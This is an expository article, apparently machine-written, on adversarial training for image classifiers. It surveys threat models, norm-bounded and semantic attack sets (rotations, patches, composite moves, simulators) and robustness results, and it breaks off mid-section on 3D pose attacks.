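# Adversarial training against attackers defined by a threat model, and its reach to objects in unusual contexts

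## Adversarial training and what a threat model specifies

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, programs that take in a photograph and return one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". The classifier receives the photograph as a long row of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). It then uses many layers of arithmetic and millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to calculate a probability for each label.

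To set the model's parameters, the developer collects photographs with correct labels and computes a loss for each one, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability and rises steeply as that probability falls towards zero. The training program uses calculus to find the gradient, which gives the direction of change in each parameter that would raise the loss. It then moves each parameter a little in the opposite direction, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The model's clean accuracy is the share of photographs held back from training that it labels correctly. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, which holds very small photographs in ten classes, or ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training pictures.

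*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that networks with high accuracy on ordinary images misclassified altered images that people could not tell apart from the originals. These altered images, now called adversarial examples, lay close to virtually every test image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that an attacker can make them with little computation. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values instead of the parameters, then moves every pixel value by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. In the paper's best-known demonstration, ε was about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, but it was enough to make a strong ImageNet classifier label a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

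Their explanation starts with a model that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m and the attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size does very little because its effects on the total mostly cancel. Random noise was also of little use in training. On handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, and networks trained on random noise did about as badly (86.2% and 90.4%). Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

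### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method into the general form that most later work uses:

**min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]**

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. An ordinary input is x, and its correct label is y. The attack set S(x) holds every input the attacker may substitute for x, and x′ is any one of them. The model f produces the output f(x′), and the loss L compares that output with y. "Max over x′ in S(x)" means finding the substitute with the highest loss. This inner search is the attacker's job. E is the average over all the pairs of inputs and labels the model may meet, or in practice, the training set. "Min over θ" is the developer's job, which is to find the model parameters θ that make the average worst-case loss as low as possible. Ordinary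 training is the special case in which S(x) contains only x.

This form is attractive because if the loss is small even at the worst point of S(x), no permitted attack on x succeeds, whatever method the attacker uses. That guarantee depends on the inner search finding the worst point, and no practical method can ensure this for neural networks.

### One round of training on a norm-bounded attack set

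In most of the literature, S(x) is norm-bounded, meaning it contains every picture whose difference from x, measured by a fixed norm, is at most ε. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, or eight levels up or down, so a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 such values, so there are far too many permitted pictures to try one by one.

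Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search this set. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses typical settings of ten steps, each of size 2/255. With those settings, one round for a photograph labeled "cat" goes as follows.

1. The program picks a random starting picture inside the permitted range. A pixel value of 100 might start at 103.
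2. It runs the model, computes the loss for the label "cat", and computes the gradient of that loss for each of the 3,072 pixel values.
3. It keeps only the sign of each gradient and moves each value two levels in the direction that raises the loss. The 103 becomes 105.
4. It projects the picture back into the attack set. Any value that has left the range goes to the nearest permitted one, so that a later move from 107 to 109 ends at 108.
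5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken ten steps. Ten steps of two levels can cross the whole range of sixteen from any starting point.
6. It treats the final picture as a training example, still with the label "cat", and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on it.

The worst case for a photograph may change when the parameters do, so the program has to search again each time it returns to that photograph. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) estimates that when the search takes T steps, adversarial training requires T + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or eleven times as much with the settings above. The computation can increase further because the harder task may need more passes through the data, and Mądry and colleagues found that it also needs a larger network.

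Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. This is good evidence that the search can be trusted for one kind of attack set and one family of search methods, though it cannot rule out rare, isolated points with a much higher loss. A search that fails to find a successful attack makes the model look robust even if such an attack exists. By 2018 later attacks had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. Evaluators now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks, and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still gets right after the attacker has searched. This figure is an upper limit, since a better search could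 lower it.

### Other attack sets, and the label that stays fixed

The objective allows S(x) to be defined by something other than the size of pixel changes. S(x) could instead contain every rotation of x up to thirty degrees, every view of the same object from another camera position, or every version of a road sign with one sticker on it. Mądry and colleagues named richer notions of visual similarity as an important direction for research. Mucsányi and colleagues discuss alternatives including smooth warps of the image, physical stickers and changes to an object's 3D pose.

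Norms match human vision poorly, which is a good reason to look beyond them. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel alters many pixel values by large amounts, especially along the edges of objects, yet hardly anyone would notice. Two pictures at the same distance from an original can also look very different, one almost untouched and the other plainly spoiled.

A new attack set needs a new method of searching for attacks. Projected gradient descent works on pixels because their values can change in small steps and the nearest permitted value is obvious. Neither is true when the attacker chooses among a thousand backgrounds.

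The more serious difficulty is that the changed input may no longer match its label. The objective changes the input from x to x′ but keeps the label y, so training penalises the model for giving x′ any other label. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as labelling new points by copying the label of a nearby point instead of asking a person. For the smallest changes, they argued soundly that a classifier should not respond to differences that a camera or file format discards. A limit of 8/255 is already several times the smallest difference an 8-bit file can record, but people still see the same object, so it remains safe to keep the label. Larger changes can make the label wrong. A norm limit large enough to let an attacker redraw the whole background of a handwritten 3 would also allow pictures of an 8, and training on those pictures would penalise the model for correct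 answers. Anyone who replaces small pixel changes with visible ones therefore has to show separately that the label is still correct.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge, starting point and options

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and S(x) is only the part of it that fits into the formula. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the fullest treatment of the rest in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles a harmless original. They ask the following questions about any such attacker.

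A threat model specifies the attacker's goal. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model makes one particular error, such as labeling a cat "dog", while any wrong label counts as success in an untargeted attack.

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows. At one extreme, a white-box attacker has the model's parameters and training data. At the other, a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, perhaps with a limit on the number of tries.

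A threat model specifies what input the attacker starts from. Some attackers must work with an input they are given, while others can choose the most favourable input or build one from scratch.

*What may the attacker do to the input?* This is the question of options, and it decides what S(x) contains.

A threat model specifies who moves first and whether the game repeats. If the attacker has to commit to a method before the defender builds the model, that method produces a fixed stream of inputs that the defender can sample and train on. The attacker is much better off going second, with a finished model to probe. In spam filtering, the two sides take turns indefinitely.

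The training round described above uses one possible threat model. The attacker is untargeted, has full knowledge of the model, receives a random photograph, may change each pixel value by up to eight levels, and moves after the defender.

Gilmer and colleagues then sort attackers' options into five kinds, from the tightest to the loosest.

| Kind of option | Starting input | What the attacker must respect | Example |
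|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | A person cannot tell the result from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | The content survives: a picture of a particular person still clearly shows that person | Pirated pay-per-view stream |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | The input seems genuine to a person | Hidden command to a voice assistant |
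| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | The input carries a required payload, such as a cat, though any cat will do | Email spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The pay-per-view case shows that an attack need not be subtle. A pirate streams a boxing match to people who have not paid for it, and the rights holder uses a statistical model to spot copies. The pirate has to keep the fight watchable but is otherwise free to crop the picture, put a large border around it or film a television screen. The viewers want to see the fight and will tolerate these changes. An attack set limited to invisible changes would leave out the tricks that real pirates use.

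In the voice-assistant case, the attacker wants a device in someone's home to unlock a door or place an order, and hides the command in a voicemail or a television advertisement. The sound need not resemble any particular original, but it must not alarm a listener. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that the example requires a person in the room and a device that does not confirm the order aloud. If nobody is there to hear, the attacker can play any sound, and the attack becomes unconstrained.

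### Why defences against tiny changes match few real attackers

More than fifty of the defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed assumed that the attacker receives a random input and may add a perturbation under a norm limit. Many cited security as the motive, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find any real product or service whose attackers would have to keep the changed input indistinguishable from the original. Attackers might often prefer a subtle change, but they can use something cruder if that fails.

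The examples in the defence papers are unconvincing because the attackers have simpler options. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A driver who wants to defeat a traffic camera can use a spray that overexposes the number plate, which also defeats the people who review the photographs. Five years later, Mucsányi and colleagues argued similarly that an intruder who can alter the pixels of digital images inside a secure system, and who also has the exact model, might as well change the prediction directly.

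Gilmer and colleagues consider an attacker who changes nothing and simply submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on clean inputs. Gilmer and colleagues also tried two crude attacks on Mądry and colleagues' defence for handwritten digits, the best at the time. Altering only the background pixels reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a single random line across the digit fooled the model after a median of six tries and required no knowledge of the model.

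Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in print with part of this. In Goodfellow's view, what matters is how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error, and the right balance between clean and robust accuracy depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. This refines the complaint, but the complaint still applies because the developer has to believe that such attackers exist.

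There are stronger reasons to study tiny perturbations. They make testing easier because a researcher can create endless new inputs and reuse the labels of the originals. An error on such an input is also a clear sign that the model has not learned what people mean by "cat". Goodfellow and colleagues had chosen the problem partly because it was easy to score, and they hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, however, the best defences seemed not to work against other kinds of attack.

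Safety provides a broader reason for adversarial training. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) define a hazard as a source of danger and a threat as a hazard with intent behind it. They use robustness to mean withstanding both adversaries and unusual situations. On this view, an attacker can be a way to find weaknesses that ordinary use would eventually expose, and the attack set should then resemble situations that may arise in ordinary use.

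### Current results under norm-bounded attack

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. Robust accuracy has risen considerably since, helped by larger networks and tens of millions of training pictures made by image generators. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results of 186 models from RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, whose newest entries date from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) came very close to the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 result with a different type of network and had higher clean accuracy. All figures below are for ℓ∞ attacks with AutoAttack.

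| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Leaderboard's most robust, from Bunzel | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Huang and colleagues | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Leaderboard's most robust, from Bunzel | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Huang and colleagues | 76.30% | 56.42% |

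After nearly a decade of work on the easiest attack set to define and search, an attacker with full knowledge of the model still succeeds on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures and well over a third of ImageNet pictures. Robust models are also less accurate on clean pictures than the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Part of this difference comes from better network designs, but when Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design, the average loss was still 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. An attacker who only submits unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures would fool the leaderboard's most robust model 6.4% of the time and the best undefended one 0.5% of the time.

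A photograph of a sofa on a glacier shows a context change, in which a familiar object appears where it is almost never seen but keeps its correct label. Anyone can tell it from a picture of the same sofa in a living room, so the change is not an indistinguishable perturbation. If the attacker receives a photograph of a particular sofa and may replace only its surroundings, the change is a content-preserving perturbation, and S(x) is the set of that sofa's possible backgrounds. If the attacker may use any sofa, the attack belongs with the content-constrained inputs. There is then no original x, and the developer would have to attach the attack set to the label instead. If the photograph must also look genuine, the input is non-suspicious as well. If nobody arranged the scene, the sofa is a hazard rather than a threat in Hendrycks and Mazeika's sense. In all these cases, the new background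 changes a large share of the pixel values by far more than eight levels, which puts the picture outside every attack set in the table of results.

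## First view: write down the attacker's moves and train against them

The most direct way to build an attack set of visible changes is to write down the attacker's moves by hand, such as turning the picture or covering part of it with a sticker. Each move has settings, such as an angle, and each setting has a range. S(x) then contains every picture the moves can make from x. Most of the moves below are semantic perturbations, which visibly change what a scene contains or how it looks without changing the correct label.

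The main argument for such a list is that anyone can check whether it covers a given picture and dispute whether it matches what a real attacker could do. The developer chooses ranges within which people would keep giving the same label, as they would for a lorry tilted by twenty degrees, so nobody has to relabel the changed pictures. Robust accuracy is also easier to measure, because with only three settings an evaluator can try hundreds of combinations spread evenly over the ranges and record the worst result, which is impossible with thousands of separate pixel values.

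### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied an attacker who controls only three numbers: an angle of up to 30 degrees either way, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. Each shift can be up to about 10% of the picture's size, or three pixels on CIFAR-10. A program rotates the picture about its centre, shifts it and fills the empty corners with black. Where a rotated pixel lands between grid points, the program blends neighbouring pixels, so the result changes smoothly with the angle and shifts. The loss therefore has a gradient with respect to all three numbers, and projected gradient descent can search over them.

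It searches them badly. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary classifiers when the attacker chooses the settings in different ways.

| How the attacker chooses | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| At random | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random combinations | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of a grid of 775 combinations | 2.8% | 31.4% |

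Two hundred gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a random choice did. To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual pictures against the angle and the shift. The plots had many separate peaks, most of them low, and a gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there. A model may be wrong at one angle, right at a slightly larger one and wrong again beyond that. For small pixel changes, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that searches from different starting points ended at similar losses. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) later confirmed that grid search finds the most successful attacks using rotations and shifts, and that it is practical because there are only three settings to search.

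The grid has five values for each shift and 31 angles, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations. That is cheap enough for a test but too slow for training. Engstrom and colleagues trained with a rougher search:

1. The program draws ten random combinations of angle and shifts from the permitted ranges.
2. It makes the ten pictures and runs the model on each.
3. It keeps the picture with the highest loss.
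4. It adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on that picture, with the original label.

This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. The factor stays below ten because the program computes a gradient only for the picture it keeps. The next table compares this method with other kinds of training. "Attacked" means the evaluator tried all 775 combinations.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
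|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| One random rotation and shift per picture | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |

On ImageNet, training on random rotations and shifts lowered clean accuracy by ten points and gave almost no protection against attack. Training on the worst of ten random changes to each image raised accuracy under attack by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy, a much better tradeoff than norm-bounded training usually gives. On handwritten digits, choosing the worst change made little difference, because training on random changes alone already raised accuracy under attack from 26.0% to 95.8%.

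Engstrom and colleagues improved the results further by having the model classify several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each input and return the most common label. Combined with worst-of-ten training, this raised accuracy under rotation and shift attacks to 82% on CIFAR-10 but only 56% on ImageNet.

### A rectangle in place of stickers and spectacles

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) starts from three attacks that other researchers had demonstrated on real objects: patterned spectacle frames that fool face recognition, stickers that make a classifier mistake a stop sign for another sign, and a printed patch that works on almost any object. Each attack covers part of the view, and an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion has to keep that part small. The paper therefore replaces all three with one simplified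 move, in which the attacker places a fixed-size rectangle anywhere in the picture and fills it with any pattern.

The inner search has to find both a position and a pattern. Running projected gradient descent at every position would be slow, so the program separates the two tasks:

1. It slides a plain grey rectangle across the picture, two pixels at a time for road signs and five for faces, and records the loss at each stop.
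2. It fixes the rectangle at the position with the highest loss.
3. It runs projected gradient descent on the pixels inside the rectangle, with a limit high enough to allow bold patterns.
4. It trains the model on the result, with the original label.

A road sign in these tests is 32 pixels wide, so the first step tries at most 16 × 16 = 256 positions. A faster version computes the gradient of the loss for the unaltered picture and tries only the positions where the pixels under the rectangle affect the loss most (ten for signs, thirty for faces).

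Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik compared this training with norm-bounded adversarial training and with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input (1,000 here) and returns the most common label. They attacked all the models with stickers on stop signs. The table shows how the best version of each defence performed against the strongest attack.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, all signs | Accuracy on stop signs with stickers |
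|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 25% |
| Norm-bounded training | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| Rectangle training, faster search | 95.8% | 84% |
| Rectangle training, full search | 92.5% | 90.5% |

The test had only 40 stop signs, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points. The two versions of rectangle training differ by fewer than three signs, which may be chance. The lead over randomized smoothing is about eleven signs, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the full search lowered clean accuracy by six points.

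Face recognition gave a similar result. The test used photographs of ten people, and the spectacle frames covered 6.5% of each picture. Under strong attack, accuracy fell below 40% for the best norm-bounded model and below 20% for randomized smoothing. The norm-bounded model recognised fewer than 70% of the faces even without the frames. Models trained on rectangles did far better than either. Against a patch covering 10% of the picture, rectangle training kept accuracy at 97.8%. Norm-bounded training and smoothing scored 34.4% and 36.3%, both worse than the 41.2% of an undefended model.

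Norm-bounded training failed because it used the wrong attack set, not because it was too hard for the models to learn. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik checked this by attacking the same models with small pixel changes. When each pixel value could change by at most four levels, a face model with norm-bounded training kept 83.8% accuracy, while the undefended model kept 1.7%.

In these experiments, the program pasted the sticker and spectacle patterns into digital pictures, and nobody printed or wore them. This favours the attacker, because a printed pattern also has to keep working as the distance and viewing angle change.

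### Several moves at once

An attacker who can turn a picture can usually brighten it too. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, let the attacker combine six moves:

| Move | Range |
|---|---|
| Hue | Any turn of the colour wheel |
| Saturation | Multiply by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Contrast | Multiply by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | Add or subtract up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
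| Rotation | Up to 10 degrees either way |
| Pixel noise | Norm limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

The program applies the moves one after another, and their order changes the result. For example, a pixel might have a value of 0.9, with a brightness increase of 0.2 and a contrast factor of 0.7. If brightness comes first, the value rises to 1.1, the program cuts it to the maximum of 1, and contrast lowers it to 0.7. If contrast comes first, the value falls to 0.63, and brightness then raises it to 0.83.

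The inner search therefore has to choose both the settings and the order. For the settings, the program takes one move at a time and improves it with a few gradient steps before going on to the next. The order is harder, because six moves have 720 possible orders and there is no gradient between one order and another. Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations*, an earlier version of the work, describe the order as a square table with a row for each place in the sequence and a column for each move. A 1 in row two under "hue" means that hue comes second. Hsiung and colleagues let the entries be fractions, with every row and column adding up to 1, and improve the order as follows:

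1. At each place in the sequence, the program applies every move separately and blends the resulting pictures, using the fractions in that row as weights.
2. It computes the loss on the final blend and the gradient of that loss for every fraction in the table.
3. It increases the fractions that raise the loss most, then rescales the rows and columns until they again add up to 1.
4. It converts the fractions into a definite order with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching workers to jobs.
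5. It searches for the worst settings in the new order and repeats the process, up to five times in the tests.

Choosing the order this way raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet, compared with random orders. It made less difference in training. On CIFAR-10, training with chosen orders raised accuracy against all six moves only from 18.8% to 21.8%, and took 28 hours instead of 16 on the same eight processors. Hsiung and colleagues used random orders for ImageNet, where training already took about three days on 64 processors. They also started from models that had already had norm-bounded training, because training from scratch against so many moves was unstable.

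The results below are for one type of network, with the attacker choosing the order. "Five moves" leaves out pixel noise.

| Test | Training | Clean | Five moves | All six moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Norm-bounded | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Composite | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.1% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Norm-bounded | 62.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
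| ImageNet | Composite | 60.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

Norm-bounded training halved accuracy against the five visible moves. Composite training greatly improved accuracy against them, but accuracy fell to about a third of that level once the attacker could also add pixel noise. Training against the longer list of moves also weakened protection against pixel noise alone. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the composite model kept 41.9% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for the norm-bounded model.

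Hsiung and colleagues also took ten top models from the RobustBench leaderboard and re-ranked them by their accuracy under the composite attack. The new ranking correlated with the old one at less than 0.4. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but a high place on the leaderboard is clearly weak evidence of robustness to changes of colour and angle.

Even a move written by hand, such as a change of hue, can make an image's label wrong. A blue frog is still a frog, so any hue is safe on CIFAR-10. But ImageNet has a class for Granny Smith apples, and few people would give that label to a red apple. The developer has to check each move's range against the classes that the model must tell apart.

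### The size of the search

If the attacker has five moves and each can take ten values, applying them in a fixed order gives 10⁵ = 100,000 versions of every photograph. Five moves have 120 possible orders, which brings the total to 12 million. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so with a fixed order, a full grid search would run the model five billion times in one pass through the collection. Adding a sixth move with ten values would multiply that by ten, while allowing twenty values for each of the original five moves would multiply it by 32.

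The number of gradient steps grows much more slowly, because each move adds to the total instead of multiplying it. Hsiung and colleagues applied five moves in a fixed order, with ten steps per move and five starting points, for 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 steps per photograph. Each step takes a few times as much compute as running the model, but the total is still a tiny fraction of the grid's. In their comparison, this search also found more successful attacks than grid search, since a grid cannot test values between its points.

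That seems to contradict Engstrom and colleagues, who found gradients almost useless for rotations and shifts. Differences in the settings may explain this, since Hsiung and colleagues allowed a third of the rotation and no shifts, and restarted the search several times. Even so, the longer list of moves makes robustness harder to measure than in the three-setting case. Nobody can try all the combinations, so the accuracy figures for composite attacks are only upper limits.

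### Attributes that have no formula

*Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, 2021) addresses a developer who knows which attributes will vary in use, such as size or material, but has no pictures of the new conditions. The developer lists the attributes and supplies a program that can change them. For rotation and scale, the program can be a simple formula applied to pixel positions. No such formula turns a rubber cube into a metal one, so for size, shape and material, Gokhale and colleagues used an image generator that had learned from the training pictures.

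After a period of ordinary training, the program adjusts a photograph's attributes in 15 small steps. Each step moves the attributes, and the model's internal representation of the picture, further from the original. A second term in the calculation keeps the classification loss low, so that the new picture still belongs to its class. The method is only loosely adversarial, because the standard inner search instead looks for the picture with the highest loss. The program adds the new pictures to the training set and repeats the process at intervals.

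To test the method, Gokhale and colleagues built CLEVR-Singles, a set of computer-generated scenes with one block each. The model has to name the block's colour, while the block's shape, size, material and position vary. In the harder test, every training picture showed a rubber or metal block in the northern half, and every test picture showed one in the southern half. An ordinary model named 99.8% of the colours correctly in familiar positions and 59.9% in the new ones. In the new positions, attribute-guided training reached 69.5%, and the best competing method, which altered only pixel values, reached 65.5%. In an easier test with new pairings of size and position, the ordinary model scored 89.9%, attribute-guided training 95.2% and the best competing method 94.5%.

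These are modest gains on a very simple task. One possible reason is that the image generator was trained on the same pictures, none of which showed a block in the southern half. The generator can also make the label wrong. When Gokhale and colleagues gave more weight to novelty, it produced scenes with several blocks of different colours, for which no single colour was correct.

### Protection at the edge of the list

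The usual objection to all these methods is that they may protect the model only against what the developer thought to include, and the experiments give this a good deal of support. Norm-bounded training left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 6.0% against rotations and shifts, and on handwritten digits it reduced accuracy under that attack from 26.0% to 1.2%. Rectangle training did not protect face models against small pixel changes. With a limit of four levels, one version scored 1.1%, compared with 1.7% for the undefended model. Even a trivial omission can matter. Engstrom and colleagues trained models on rotated pictures with black corners, then tested them on pictures whose corners held a mirror image of the scene, and accuracy dropped significantly. Training on a mixture of both kinds fixed the problem, but this was possible only because someone had noticed it.

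Protection can also fail within a single kind of move when the attack is larger than the ones used in training. The face models had trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the picture. One of them kept 97.2% accuracy when the patch covered 15% of the picture and 81.2% at 20%, but fell to 24.2% at 25%.

More recent work has found similar gaps. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, attacked face recognition with realistic edits to a person's age, pose, expression or accessories. They tested several existing defences, including rectangle training. Those designed for other attacks added at most 6.0 points of robust accuracy against the main attack. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, studied object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. Training on patches alone gave poor protection against clothing printed with an adversarial pattern, which covers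 most of a person's body. Doubling the patch size made the detectors less robust, perhaps because a patch that large can hide the whole object.

Training against the listed attacks can also protect against some unlisted ones, which is called transfer. Rectangle training also worked against patches shaped like triangles, circles and hearts. On road signs, though not on faces, it also helped against small pixel changes, raising accuracy from 61.6% to between 76.6% and 79.5% when each pixel could change by at most four levels. Gokhale and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model against only blur and random noise, and its accuracy in simulated fog, snow and frost rose from 70.6% to 77.8%. Li and colleagues extended patch training to more attacks by adding faint noise across the whole picture. Against one kind of adversarial clothing not used in training, their detector scored 29.7 points higher than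 the best earlier defence on a standard measure of detection accuracy. None of these papers offers a way to predict transfer before running the test.

Another criticism is that the listed attacks are too weak to teach the model much. *Robust Deep Learning Models Against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (2023) argues that changing attributes lowers accuracy much less than pixel-level attacks do, especially when the list is short. The composite results partly support this, since five visible moves reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 44.2%, while pixel noise reduced it to 0%. But rotations and shifts alone reduced such a model's accuracy to 2.8%, so a short list can still describe a strong attacker.

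Defenders of the hand-written list reply that a real attacker's tools are also limited, so a defence needs to cover only what the attacker can do. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik point out that stickers on a stop sign look like ordinary vandalism, while a poster covering the whole sign would arouse suspicion. On this view, the collapse at 25% matters little because an attacker could hardly wear a patch that size unnoticed, and pixel noise is irrelevant because a person in front of a camera cannot alter every pixel.

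The reply is sound when the developer knows the attacker's tools, and the stop-sign results show how much a well-matched list can achieve. It is weaker when the limit depends on a person noticing something odd, because many cameras have nobody watching them. Adversarial clothing may not look suspicious even to a person, and a list of small rectangles does not cover it. The attacker also usually moves second and can look for whatever the developer left out. If there is no attacker, as when a camera records an unfamiliar scene, the argument from limited tools does not apply, and the developer has to foresee what the world may present. Gokhale and colleagues address this situation, but their method still requires someone to name the kinds of change in advance.

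## Second view: take the attacker's moves from a simulator or a learned generator

Many everyday changes to a scene have no formula. A short program can rotate a photograph of a road sign, but nobody can write down the arithmetic that turns a sunny photograph of the sign into one taken in a snowstorm. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) uses this example to argue that developers should find or build a program that can make the change, then let the attacker control it. The program may be a simulator, which builds a three-dimensional scene from settings such as a car's position and draws what a camera would record, or a generator, a neural network that has learned from example pictures how to make the change.

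Robey and colleagues call this program G. It takes an input x and a list of settings δ, and returns the changed input G(x, δ). If Δ is the permitted range of settings, training has this objective:

**min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f(G(x, δ)), y) ]**

The attack set S(x) contains every picture that G can make from x. If G adds δ to the pixel values and Δ limits the size of δ, the formula describes norm-bounded training. If G rotates the picture, the formula describes a move from a hand-written list. This view adds a G that nobody could write by hand. δ also usually has far fewer entries than the picture has pixel values, so the attacker has fewer numbers to search over.

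### Errors that matter on a simulated road

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, argue for searching over changes that could arise where the model is used. They also argue that a developer should look for errors that make the whole system fail, since many errors do no harm. Their example is an emergency braking system that must always keep a car more than two metres from any obstacle. It relies on a camera and an image classifier. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, so they search over three settings of a simulated road instead: the distance of the car ahead, its sideways position and the brightness of the picture. The search works as follows:

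1. The program simulates the braking system with two imaginary classifiers, one that is always right and one that is always wrong.
2. It keeps the situations in which the system is safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the useless one. Only in these can a classifier's error cause a failure.
3. It spreads test points evenly over those situations, draws the pictures and runs the real classifier on them.
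4. It puts each error back into the full simulation to see whether the gap falls below two metres.

With a standard ImageNet classifier, Inception-v3, the search found a misclassified car that was too far away to be a hazard. It also found one driving slightly on the wrong side of the road, close enough that the error might cause a failure. The usual inner search would rank these two pictures by loss alone, regardless of how dangerous the error is. Dreossi and colleagues propose retraining the classifier on the pictures where the error is dangerous.

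A simulator also makes adversarial training easier because the images don't have to be labelled by hand. If the developer puts a car in the scene, the correct label is "car" at every setting, provided that a person could still recognise the car in the picture.

### Strange poses of familiar objects

That proviso matters in the best-known attack of this kind. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects, each from a different ImageNet class. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus, and ten were street objects, such as a traffic light. A renderer, the part of a simulator that draws the picture, placed each object against a plain background. The attacker controlled six numbers, three for rotation and three for position.

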